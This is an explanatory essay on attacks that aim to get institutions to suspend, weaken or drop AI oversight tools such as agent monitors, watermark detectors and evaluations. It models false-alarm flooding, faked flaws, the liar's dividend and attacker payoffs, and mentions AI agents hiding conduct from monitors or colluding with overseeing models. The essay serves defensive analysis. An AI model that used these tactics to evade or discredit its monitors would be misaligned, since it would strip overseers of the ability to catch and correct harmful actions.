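# Attacks That Aim to Discredit AI Oversight Tools

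## What it means to discredit an oversight tool

Oversight tools check what an artificial intelligence (AI) system or its users do or produce. They include monitors, content filters, watermark detectors and evaluations. AI developers, the companies that deploy AI and the platforms that carry its output all rely on them. Most research on attacking these tools deals with ways to get past them. A discrediting attack instead aims to make an institution distrust a tool enough to suspend, weaken or drop it. The attack can succeed without defeating the tool.

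A monitor reads the record of what an AI agent did and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. OpenAI runs one on its internal coding agents. It reviews sessions after they end, analyses the agents' tool use and internal reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026).

A watermark detector looks for a hidden signal that an AI generator wrote into its output. The detector that Google DeepMind describes in *Google SynthID* lets anyone check whether an image, video or audio file came from Google's AI or from that of partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. OpenAI's own verification tool looks for the same watermark and for content credentials (C2PA), which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, attached to the file. OpenAI concedes in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*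 (2026) that no detection method is foolproof. If its tool finds no signal, it reaches no conclusion, because people can remove the signal.

The result of a pre-release evaluation of a model can create obligations for its developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which covers tests of whether a model can and will undermine its own safeguards, for instance by colluding with the models that oversee it. If a model can and will do this and also has dangerous capabilities, the developer has to show that its safeguards would still work despite that behaviour.

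A discrediting attack targets the people who can switch off one of these tools or stop acting on its results. A security team can mute a monitor, a platform can stop displaying watermark results, and a company's leadership can decide that a bad evaluation result no longer holds up a release.

### Subversion and discrediting

Subversion means evading an oversight tool while it stays in use. Someone who strips the watermark from a generated image wants people to keep using the detector, because a negative result helps only if others give it some weight. Similarly, an agent that hides its conduct from a monitor benefits from a clean report only if others give that report some weight.

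This dependence limits what a subverter can do. *Position: Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems* (2025) describes what happens when an attacker corrupts an AI adviser's recommendations too often or too visibly. Users notice the errors, lose trust and stop consulting the model, at which point the attack "can no longer influence decisions". The attack has then failed if the attacker wanted to steer those decisions, but succeeded if the attacker wanted people to stop using the model.

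Security engineers made the same distinction more than twenty years ago. In *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues listed an attacker's possible intentions towards LOCKSS, a network of computers on which libraries preserve academic journals. Their "Stealth" adversary wants to damage the system and must avoid detection until the damage is complete. Their "Nuisance" adversary wants "to discredit the system by continually raising intrusion alarms", so that administrators disable the alarms or learn to ignore them. It does not aim to damage the system or stop it from running, though it may be preparing for some other attack. The designers were considering what could happen, and they cite no real Nuisance attack.

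An attacker who wants to discredit an oversight tool needs the institution to notice something and conclude from it that the tool cannot be trusted, whereas a subverter needs to go unnoticed. Defenders who measure only how much harmful material got past the tool may miss a discrediting attack entirely, because such an attack does not require any to get through.

### Three routes

**Exposing a real flaw.** Every tool has flaws, and an attacker who finds one only has to publicize it. An attacker targeting watermarking, for example, could accurately repeat criticism that is already published. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) cites a result that, under some assumptions about the ability to paraphrase, anyone can remove any text watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) sums up the critics' view of AI watermarks as "technically brittle, epistemically ambiguous, and politically ineffective".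 Because the flaw is real, the institution cannot deny it and has to explain how much it matters, which is harder to get across.

**Faking a flaw.** The attacker can also invent the failure. In election security, this is called a perception hack, an operation that makes people believe a system was compromised, whether or not it was. Klepper and Cassidy (2024), in *The US election system is secure. But human nature is a vulnerability*, note that such an operation may include a small real breach, in which the attacker steals just enough to make a video look authentic and changes no votes. A forged log that appears to show a monitor approving a dangerous action would work in the same way.

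The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for a related idea, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. A discrediting attack targets the tool that checks evidence rather than a particular piece of evidence. The same person may have a motive to do both, because a trusted detector makes a false denial harder to sustain.

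**Causing real errors.** Here the attacker causes the tool to make real errors, usually false positives, or false alarms, in which the tool flags a harmless item. (A false negative is a harmful item that the tool misses.) False positives also occur in normal operation. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) cites surveys of computer security that put the rate of false alerts between 20% and 32%.

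Reviewers see a tool's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. In a hypothetical example, a monitor checks a million agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless sessions, or about 1,000. Its precision is 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%. If an attacker adds another 1,000 harmless sessions that trigger the monitor, precision falls to 90 out of 2,090, or about 4%. The monitor still catches the same 90 harmful sessions, but it looks about half as reliable to reviewers.

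In *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) showed that they could trigger at will almost every alarm in the rule files of Snort, a program that watches network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic matches the pattern of a known attack. One use they foresaw was an "Evidence Reputability Attack", in which planted false alarms cast doubt on all the evidence that the program supplies. They did not test whether false alarms would make any organisation stop believing Snort's alarms.

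The closest equivalent for AI oversight is *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025). It considers a website where one model classifies posts, for example as hate speech, and a second model, the detector, checks whether somebody has altered a post to fool the first. A human moderator reviews whatever the detector flags. Rusert altered texts so that the detector flagged them but the classifier still classified them correctly. The moderator then sees an alarm but nothing wrong. Across four datasets of news and film reviews, the attack lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 20 to 71 points. However, someone did tamper with those texts, so the alarms were arguably correct, and a company that dropped the detector because of them would be dropping it for correct alarms.

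Attackers may provoke the same errors for other reasons. An availability attack makes a tool produce so many errors, usually false positives, that it stops being useful, as researchers showed with an email spam filter. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) named three purposes for flooding an intrusion detector with alerts: to exhaust the computer it runs on, to desensitise security staff, and to hide a real attack. *RADAMS* (2021) treats overloading human attention as a separate type of attack, "informational denial-of-service". *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that trigger a chatbot's safety filter on innocent requests in order to lock out legitimate users. Switching the filter off would end such an attack, but it is the result an attacker trying to discredit the filter wants.

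| Attacker's aim | What the attacker needs from the institution | Must the tool stay in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Get harmful material past the tool | That it goes on accepting clean results | Yes |
| Lock out legitimate users | That it goes on enforcing wrong flags | Yes |
| Hide a real attack among false alarms | That it reads the alerts too slowly, or ignores them | No, but it may |
| Discredit the tool | That it suspends, weakens or drops the tool | No |

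Spoofing, or making a detector attribute content to a source that did not produce it, can also serve more than one aim. *MarkSec* (2026) classes it as an attack that seeks false attribution rather than watermark removal. It may first harm the author of a genuine text that gets labeled "AI-generated", but if it happens often enough, people also lose trust in the detector.

### Four outcomes

An attack that "undermines trust" in an oversight tool can have at least four different effects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Writers on this subject often use the phrase without saying which effect they mean.

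*Lower public trust* means that people outside the institution doubt the tool while it runs as before. *On-Device Watermarking* predicts, without survey evidence, that if attackers can get authentic content labelled as AI-made (spoofing), the public will lose all trust in watermark detection, even where the detector otherwise performs well.

*Suspension* means that the institution switches the tool off for a time, usually pending a review or repair, though the tool may never come back into use.

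*Weakening* leaves the tool running with less effect. Staff raise the alarm threshold, filter out a noisy category, or restrict a monitor that could stop actions to only recording them. Patton and colleagues described a version in which an administrator investigates a pattern of activity, finds it harmless, and ignores it from then on. The attacker then uses that pattern for the real intrusion. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) raises a similar possibility for AI-run security work, where benign-looking activity can make the automation more likely to downgrade an alert. Weakening is the hardest outcome to see from outside because the tool still appears in every list of safeguards.

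*Abandonment* means that the institution gives up the tool for good. In Rusert's account, the company either pays for a new detector or stops using attack detectors altogether. The second choice leaves a gap in the company's defenses.

Lower public trust alone does not meet the definition of a successful discrediting attack. It may lead to the other outcomes if the institution answers to the public, as an election office does. This is less likely for a company's internal monitor, since few outsiders know how it performs.

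Even inside an institution, trust in a tool and use of it can differ. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance*, measure trust in an AI model separately from reliance on it. They asked online workers to identify birds with help from a model that was 96% accurate, and altered some of the images so that the model got them wrong. Trust and reliance both fell further when the model was wrong about birds that people felt sure about, but how far off the wrong answer was made no significant difference. The attacker's goal is the same as in a discrediting attack, but the target was a decision aid and the subjects were individuals who could freely ignore it. An institution may have to keep running a tool it distrusts because of contracts or legal duties, and it may drop one it trusts to save money.

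### Research, criticism and attack

An honest researcher and an attacker may publish the same flaw and even use the same example. They differ in their intent, the accuracy of their claims, and how they disclose the flaw.

Disclosure is the easiest to observe. Patton and colleagues reported the weakness to the CERT Coordination Center, which handles computer security incidents, and to a US government body for protecting infrastructure. They described the method only in outline and did not release their software, but warned that others were about to release similar programs. Rusert published the code, and also proposed and tested a defence that recovers much of the lost accuracy. Both were plainly doing research but made opposite choices about releasing their attack software, so no single disclosure practice identifies an honest party.

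Accuracy is harder to judge, because a misleading report can consist of true statements. For example, researchers may have bypassed a filter under laboratory conditions, and a headline about that result can wrongly suggest that the filter does not work.

Outsiders often cannot tell the intent behind criticism of an oversight tool, because a safety researcher, a commercial rival and a user who resents being monitored could all issue the same report. It therefore makes sense to check the claim before speculating about the motive. An institution that calls every critic an attacker also risks ignoring true findings.

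Criticizing a bad tool or calling for it to be switched off is not an attack. The forum post *Blocking monitors are bad* argues against monitors that stop an AI model's harmful actions before they take effect. The worry is that blocking hides evidence of how dangerous the model is. In the post's admittedly made-up numbers, blocking cuts the risk of an incident that kills ten people from 0.01% to 0.0001%, but it also cuts the chance of discovering that the model was capable of causing one from 90% to 10%. Readers may well reject that tradeoff, but the post is still an open argument about safety.

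Dropping a tool can be the right decision. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* accepts that watermarks are of limited use for proving where a single item came from, and proposes using them instead to measure how synthetic content affects the media environment as a whole. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) judges an imperfect tool by how much safer the whole system becomes when the tool is added as an extra layer, which is a better test than whether the tool has a flaw. By that standard, many flawed tools should stay. A tool should go, regardless of who exposed its flaws, if it adds nothing or if its false alarms pull reviewers away from better checks.

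### The gap in the literature

Few publications on AI oversight name this class of attack. The most systematic treatment of oversight as a target is *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and academic partners. It models human overseers and their software as an IT system and covers six standard types of threat: spoofing (here, using stolen credentials), tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Denial of service is the closest to discrediting an oversight tool, but in that case the attacker floods the oversight system or cuts the staff off from the AI. None of the threats it describes is an attempt to persuade the organisation to give up oversight.

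The diagram by Ditz and colleagues shows where an attempt to discredit oversight would enter. Overseers send reports up to management, which holds the highest privileges in the model and sends instructions back down. A manager who has lost faith in the overseers could end oversight with one legitimate instruction. Ditz and colleagues set out to protect seven abstract assets, including confidentiality, availability and the overseers' power to intervene, but they don't include management's trust in oversight.

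Other surveys also leave out attacks that aim to discredit oversight tools. The box on attacks against AI systems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers malicious inputs, corrupted data, compromised suppliers and tampering, which all change what a model does or extract information from it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) does consider an AI agent that interferes with its own safety review, through manipulated evidence, excessive complexity or "manufactured pressure for acceptance". But that agent wants to pass the review, so it needs the review to keep its authority.

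The gap probably has practical causes. A researcher can measure a detector's accuracy in an afternoon but can't easily observe a company deciding whether to keep the detector, and a company that quietly loosens a monitor has little reason to explain the change publicly.

The evidence therefore has to come mostly from neighbouring fields, and some of it applies better than the rest. Network security is the closest match for monitors on AI agents, since in both cases software raises alarms and busy people decide which to believe. But Snort compared traffic with fixed patterns, and a monitor built on a language model may fail quite differently. Experiments on automation show how individuals react to a machine's mistakes, but an organisation's decisions depend on more than individual reactions. Elections offer the longest record of deliberate attempts to destroy confidence in a working system.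 That record applies mainly to tools the public sees, such as watermark detectors, and much less to a monitor whose logs a handful of engineers can check.

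## Why an institution may drop a tool that still works

An institution that drops a working oversight tool may be acting sensibly on what it knows. Alarms cost money to review, and managers can rarely observe directly how well a tool performs. An attacker can therefore make the tool more expensive to run, or reduce managers' confidence in it, without changing how much harm it catches.

### What false alarms cost

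A hypothetical monitor checks 100,000 actions by AI agents a day, of which 10 are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it raises about 109 alarms a day, 9 of them correct. Each review costs the company using the monitor $10, and each harmful action caught saves the company $500. An attacker then finds a way to cause 900 extra false alarms a day.

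| | Normal day | With 900 induced false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9 | 9 |
| Alarms to review | 109 | 1,009 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Cost of reviews | $1,090 | $10,090 |
| Harm avoided | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Net result | $3,410 gained | $5,590 lost |

The monitor detects as much as before, but the company now loses money by running it. Each review costs $10 and a correct alarm saves $500, so reviews save more than they cost only if precision, the share of alarms that are correct, stays above 2%. To lower precision to 2%, the attacker needs to cause 341 extra false alarms a day, or about one for every 300 actions.

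Reviewing only some of the alarms does not solve the problem. Once the attacker has added the 900 alarms, reviewing an alarm still costs $10 but is worth only $4.46 on average. If the company reviews a random tenth of them, it loses a tenth as much money but misses nine-tenths of what it would have caught by reviewing them all. It has to find a way to tell which alarms are likely to be real, accept the loss, or switch the monitor off.

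If the stakes were higher and each catch saved $50,000, the company would break even at 45,000 alarms a day. To reach that point, the attacker would have to trigger the monitor with nearly half of all traffic. But the company would also need people to read the alarms. If its staff can read only 200 a day, in random order, they will reach about 2 of the 9 correct alarms among the 1,009. The monitor would still flag 90% of harmful actions, but its reviewers would catch only about 18% of all harmful actions.

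Managers also see the costs more clearly than the savings. The cost of reviews appears in the wage bill, whereas the $500 is an estimate of harm that never happened. Anyone who doubts that estimate will want to switch the monitor off before its calculated costs exceed its savings.

The underlying difficulty is that harmful actions are rare. Axelsson analyzed this problem in software that detects network break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is 99% accurate, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

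Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are still correct. But if it catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are correct, at which point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". Adding false alarms is therefore a far more effective way to make a detector look useless than hiding intrusions from it.

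The mathematics is sound, but Axelsson's claim about the staff was a conjecture. At the time, no one had run experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so Axelsson relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. Those false alarms were also accidental, unlike the ones that Patton and colleagues deliberately induced in Snort.

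Because harmful actions are rare, it is also hard to notice when a tool is missing. About one in 100,000 of the actions the hypothetical monitor lets through is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 when the monitor is off. Either way, almost everything staff look at on a given day is harmless, so a manager who switches the monitor off may see no difference for months.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which responding to every alarm is expensive but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal. These rules help when several signals about the same user are stronger evidence than one, but they help less if an attacker can produce several signals as easily as one.

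### What one report does to belief

An attacker who exposes or fakes a flaw leaves the running costs alone and changes what managers believe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows by how much. In terms of odds:

odds that the tool is broken after a report = odds before × (how often broken tools draw such a report ÷ how often sound tools do)

Suppose managers are 90% sure that a tool is sound, and that someone always reports a flaw if a tool is broken. If 5% of sound tools are also falsely reported as flawed, one unchecked report lowers the managers' confidence from 90% to 31%. If 50% of sound tools are falsely reported, the same report lowers their confidence only to 82%.

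A single false report therefore does the most damage where false reports are rare. An attacker who keeps sending them uses up this advantage, because managers learn to give reports little weight. But the institution then discounts true warnings as well. Suppose it suspends a tool once its confidence in the tool drops below 50%. Where false reports are rare, one true report is enough to suspend a broken tool. Where half of all sound tools receive false reports, it takes four independent reports, and the broken tool stays in use until they arrive.

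Those four have to be independent. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which applies the same formula to false positives in science, points out that findings with a shared source are correlated, so additional ones soon add almost nothing. Ten news articles about one forged log, for example, should count as a single report. The paper also observes that genuine findings nearly always look convincing, so the strength of evidence depends mostly on how often false ones look convincing too. If anyone can produce a polished, technical-sounding account of a flaw, its polish should not persuade anyone that the flaw is real.

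It is optimistic to assume that broken tools always draw a report. If only half of them do, a report in the setting with few false reports leaves confidence in the tool at 47% rather than 31%. The absence of a report also becomes less reassuring, because some broken tools never draw one.

Nobody appears to have measured how often sound oversight tools attract false reports. Experience with curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, suggests that such a rate can change within months. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project ended its cash rewards for reports of security flaws on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many junk reports, many of them written with AI. By April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, yet 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before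 the junk reports surged. A project that was still as sceptical in April as it had been in January would have been far too sceptical. The people who sent the junk were not trying to get curl abandoned, so the case is evidence only about the noise around true reports, not about how attackers behave.

Some of Stenberg's correspondents urged the project to disregard anything made with AI. Stenberg (2026) answers in *ignore the slop* that reports made with AI are now typically accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because of who or what found it makes users no safer.

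### When the operator calls its critics attackers

Managers can also discount a report by deciding that its author is hostile. In the formula, this means assuming that the author would have published the same thing whether or not the tool was sound. If that is true, an unchecked report carries no information and confidence should stay at 90%, but every operator has a reason to claim that it is true.

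In February 2020, Voatz, a company that makes a phone app for voting, responded to a report by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that hackers could change votes in the app. West Virginia had used the app in the 2018 midterm elections, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Voatz made some objections that an outsider could test: the researchers had examined an Android version at least 27 releases old, had never connected to the company's servers, and had guessed how those servers worked. It then claimed that the researchers' community had spent nearly two decades trying to stop online voting, and that their "true aim" was to disrupt elections and "to sow doubt in the security of our election infrastructure".

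The security firm Trail of Bits was already reviewing the system at the time. Voatz had hired it jointly with Tusk Philanthropies, which helped pay for the pilot elections. The firm's report, *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020), came out a month later. Unlike the MIT team, the firm had the core server's source code. It confirmed the flaws MIT had reported and listed 79 findings of its own, a third of them high severity. When it checked Voatz's repairs in late February, 34 of the 48 technical problems remained unfixed.

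Voatz was right that the MIT team had worked without access to its servers, which was a good reason to check the team's claims but not to reject them. Voatz could have made the same accusation about the team's motives if the flaws had been imaginary, so the accusation could not help an election official judge the claims.

The comparison with Voatz's voting app fits some AI oversight tools better than others. A company that sells a deepfake detector has the same reason as Voatz to call its critics saboteurs. But a developer whose own evaluation is delaying a release may be glad to hear that the evaluation is flawed, so an attacker would find the developer easy to convince.

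### Whether to use a flaw or publish it

Someone who discovers a real flaw can exploit it secretly or make it public. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) provides a way to value exploiting it secretly. It defines a flaw's stealth as the chance that the flaw will still work next period if the attacker uses it now, and its persistence as the chance that it will still work if the attacker doesn't. In this model, if stealth is low and persistence is high, an attacker does best to wait for an important occasion. If the flaw is likely to disappear anyway, the attacker does best to use it at once.

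That model leaves out attackers who publish a flaw to discredit the target. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) notes in its review of the field that other researchers have compared stockpiling a flaw with disclosing it. That literature, however, mostly treats disclosure as a question of when defenders get their patch. The model needs only a small extension to cover an attacker who publishes in the hope that the institution will overreact.

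Suppose a flaw in a monitor is worth 10 units a month to an attacker, and a gain next month is worth 90% of the same gain today. If the flaw has an even chance of surviving each month of use, exploiting it in secret is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or 18.2 units. If the attacker publishes the flaw instead, they gain nothing if the institution repairs it and keeps the monitor, but 10 units a month if the institution drops the monitor, until a replacement arrives. If each month has a 90% chance of passing without a replacement, those gains are worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or 52.6 units. The attacker therefore does better by publishing if the chance that the institution drops the monitor is above 18.2 ÷ 52.6, or about 35%.

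| Chance that the flaw survives a month of use | Value of secret use | Publishing pays if the chance of a drop exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.0 | 21% |
| 50% | 18.2 | 35% |
| 80% | 35.7 | 68% |

Given these numbers, attackers keep their best flaws secret and publish the ones they are about to lose. They can also use a flaw secretly until someone notices it, then publicize it. If an institution is known to repair its tools and keep using them, attackers have little reason to publish flaws.

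Knowing about an undisclosed flaw may now be less valuable than it used to be. Axelrod and Iliev cited a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of the vulnerabilities found in two web browsers. By 2026 the curl project was regularly receiving detailed duplicate reports, because several people had run similar AI tools on the same code. If the same happens with flaws in monitors and detectors, attackers will gain less from using them secretly, and publishing them will become relatively more attractive.

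Two kinds of attacker do not have to choose between publishing a flaw and keeping it secret to get past the tool. One has found no real flaw and invents one, so publishing gives away no secret. The other, such as a commercial rival of the tool's maker, has no use for getting past the tool. Both will publish even if the chance of success is small, which is a reason to expect a fair number of unchecked reports to be false or inflated.

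### The liar's dividend as a probability

Sometimes the attacker wants people to doubt a detector because its results support a piece of evidence. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the liar's dividend as a calculation of this kind. A voter sees a political recording that carries no signed record of its origin and that a deepfake detector has passed. The probability that the recording is genuine is

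(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − c)(1 − f) + π(1 − s)]

where π is the share of recordings in circulation that are synthetic, c is the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, s is the share of synthetic recordings that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine ones that it wrongly flags. The liar's dividend is whatever is left when this probability is subtracted from one. It measures how plausibly a politician can deny a real recording.

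Suppose that 30% of recordings are synthetic, that no genuine recordings are signed, and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. If the detector catches 70% of synthetic recordings, a recording that passes has an 88% chance of being genuine. If it catches 90%, the chance rises to 96%. But once 90% of genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned recording that passes even the better detector has only a 69% chance of being genuine, because few genuine recordings are left unsigned. Darapaneni and colleagues think this is how the mechanism should work, since it puts unsigned recordings at a disadvantage.

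The same formula shows what a liar gains if people abandon the detector. With no signatures and 30% of recordings synthetic, setting s and f to zero gives a probability of 70%, so the dividend rises from 4% to 30%. If 90% of genuine recordings are signed, the dividend rises from 31% to 81%. This can happen even if the detector works as well as before, because a viewer's doubt depends on how good the viewer thinks the detector is.

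In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence at the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) argues instead that a missing credential is ordinarily neutral for footage from a war zone. The two positions are compatible if c is the share of signed recordings among files of the same origin. Witnesses' phones in a conflict may sign almost no recordings, so a missing signature would be almost no evidence against a recording. Anyone who applied the 90% figure to such footage would wrongly discredit it.

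Darapaneni and colleagues admit that real voters mostly do not revise their beliefs this way. Their model also takes the share of synthetic recordings as given, although campaigns and platforms influence it. The model therefore describes how much doubt would be reasonable, while experiments on false denials measure how much people actually feel.

### Delay as a payoff

A challenge can also benefit the challenger even if everybody eventually rejects it. Dashti calls the objection that a digital exhibit may be AI-made "synthetic doubt", and argues that it can help the objector without persuading the judges. It may delay the trial, draw the other side into an expensive dispute between experts, or reduce the weight of the exhibit. Raising the objection takes a sentence, while answering it may take original files, devices, platform records, laboratory analysis and expert testimony. *Abductive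 Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) adds that such a claim can shift the burden onto whoever must show that the material is authentic.

This is an argument about incentives. According to Dashti, no chamber of the court has yet ruled on a fully developed objection of this kind, so nobody knows how much delay one causes in practice.

Suspending an oversight tool pending review is like delaying a trial. If the company in the cost example switched its monitor off for 30 days, it would miss about 270 harmful actions. Even if the investigation then cleared the monitor completely, the company would have lost $135,000 to harm and saved only $32,700 in reviews. Suspension also makes the attack more attractive. If a flaw has an even chance of surviving each month, the attack is normally worthwhile when the chance of a permanent drop is at least 35%,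 but a guaranteed month of suspension lowers that threshold to 17%. An institution that automatically suspends any tool somebody questions therefore rewards the attacker before looking at the evidence.

Ignoring challenges until someone proves them would be no better, because critics often lack the access that proof requires. Dashti proposes asking the objector for a concrete reason, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata or a detector alert about a particular segment. The objector does not have to prove that the exhibit is fake, but merely saying that deepfakes exist does not trigger a fuller review. Dashti would also require less of the objector when the other side holds the relevant files. This exception matters a great deal for internal monitors, because outsiders almost never see their logs.

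### Cheap checks and fair comparisons

The belief example assumed that managers react to a report without checking it. If they check, they can take warnings seriously without letting every false report discredit a sound tool. Suppose half of all sound tools draw false reports, but a quick test exposes nine out of ten of these and never rejects a true report. Only 5% of sound tools then face a false report that survives the test, and a surviving report again cuts confidence in the tool to 31%.

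Whether such a test exists depends on the report. Assessing a report to curl takes hours to days, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The work is easier when the reporter supplies a way to check the claim. On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from a scanning service run by Anthropic. Each came with material to reproduce the problem, and many came with a suggested fix (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Nine days later, in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, Stenberg counted five confirmed vulnerabilities and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs.

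So most of those 45 reports were right that something was wrong but mistaken about how much it mattered. The belief example doesn't cover such cases because it treats a tool as either sound or broken. A report about an oversight tool can also be accurate without giving a reason to drop the tool.

Some claims about oversight tools are easy to test. If a critic says an input gets past a filter, the company can run that input. If someone circulates a log in which a monitor approves a dangerous action, the company can compare it with its own records, though the public has to trust the company's account of the result. A claim that a model behaved well in an evaluation only because it recognised the test is much harder to check, because no single rerun would settle it. The check also has to address the right question. Trail of Bits mentions an earlier report on Voatz that seemed to cover security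 but had only established that the app's features met users' needs.

Once managers know a flaw is real, they must decide what to compare the tool with. A perfect monitor in the cost example would catch all 10 harmful actions, raise no false alarms and gain the company $4,900 a day. The actual monitor gains $3,410. Suppose a critic then reveals a real flaw, and the monitor turns out to catch only 60% of harmful actions. It now gains $1,940, which looks poor beside $4,900 but is better than the zero gained from having no monitor. The company should prefer having no monitor only if detection falls to about 20%. It should switch to another monitor if that one would gain more than $1,940 a day after switching costs.

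Voatz made this kind of comparison when it argued that mobile voting was better than the existing options for soldiers abroad and voters with disabilities. The comparison was the right one to make, but asserting the result was not enough while serious flaws remained unfixed. A voting app can also cause new harm by recording votes wrongly, whereas an AI monitor that misses an action usually leaves things as they would have been without it, unless the company using it has relaxed other checks in reliance on it.

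An average detection rate can also mislead after the report is published. The 60% figure holds only while the people behind the harmful actions behave as they did before. If they all read the report and use the flaw, the monitor may catch none of their actions, and the critic who calls it worthless will be right until the company repairs it.

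## Experiments on false denials and false claims of hacking

The formulas so far show how much a false denial or a false report of a flaw ought to change someone's mind. Researchers have measured the actual effect by showing people a politician who calls a true story fake, or a news report about hackers attacking an election. Almost all the subjects were members of the public answering online surveys, so the results apply better to watermark detectors than to a company's internal monitor.

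*Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes two ways in which deepfakes, realistic AI-made recordings of things that never happened, help people deny the truth. A liar can produce a fake that contradicts an accusation, but someone may expose it. A liar can also call a genuine recording a deepfake. Chesney and Citron expected this second method to work better as the public learned more about deepfakes, so that the benefit to liars, which they called the liar's dividend, grows "in proportion to success in educating the public".

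Chesney and Citron also imagined something closer to a discrediting attack, in which a hostile state could use deepfakes to alarm the public and put pressure on a government to limit or abolish some of its intelligence capabilities. Public alarm about US surveillance had created that kind of pressure after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Chesney and Citron did not think such an attack would be easy, and they had no data for either prediction.

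### Calling a true story fake

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) supplied the first experimental evidence in *The Liar's Dividend*. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022, and preregistered all five by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

Each participant read or watched a report of a real scandal, in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In most of the experiments, some participants then read a response the researchers had written for the politician. In one version, the politician called the story false and appealed to general uncertainty about what is real (the "informational uncertainty" strategy). In another, the politician blamed political opponents for the story ("oppositional rallying"). In the control group, the politician stayed silent.

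Schiff and colleagues then asked whether participants would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and combined the answers into one score. They report the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

| Gain in support over silence, in standard deviations | Appeal to general uncertainty | Blaming opponents |
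|---|---|---|
| Text report, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text report, November 2022 repeat | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text report, four experiments combined | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Video, November 2022 repeat | No significant gain | 0.14 |

The gains against text reports are considerable for a single short statement. In February 2021, 44% of participants who read a text report and saw no response were unwilling to support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read one of the false claims. The claims worked even on supporters of the other party. Blaming opponents raised support for the politician by 0.28 standard deviations among fellow partisans and by 0.17 among the other party's supporters.

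False denials mostly failed against video, and Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for the one exception, which came in the second experiment. By then, the share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%. The experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it recruited people through a different survey company. The growth in awareness fits Chesney and Citron's prediction, but the appeal to general uncertainty should have benefited from it most, and that appeal still failed against video. Part of the gap between text and video may also come from the wording, because the politician had to allege that somebody had made a deepfake when responding to a video but only had to deny the story when responding to a text.

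It is less clear whether the false claims worked by making people doubt the story. Three of the four experiments that used silence as the control found no significant effect on belief. The fourth, in November 2022, used a plainer question, whether the politician "really said" the remark. In the control group 44% agreed, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. Schiff and colleagues had preregistered a different measure of belief for that experiment but preferred this one because they found it clearer, so the result needs repeating. Some people may have rewarded the politician while still thinking the story was true. If the same holds for detectors, someone who disputes a detector's result could benefit without persuading anybody that the detector was wrong.

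Trust in the media did not fall compared with the control groups. However, each participant saw only one false claim, and only 23% to 33% of the control groups trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. The result is still mildly encouraging for the use of detectors, because it suggests that a person can discredit one story without discrediting the kind of source it came from, although repeated claims might have a different effect.

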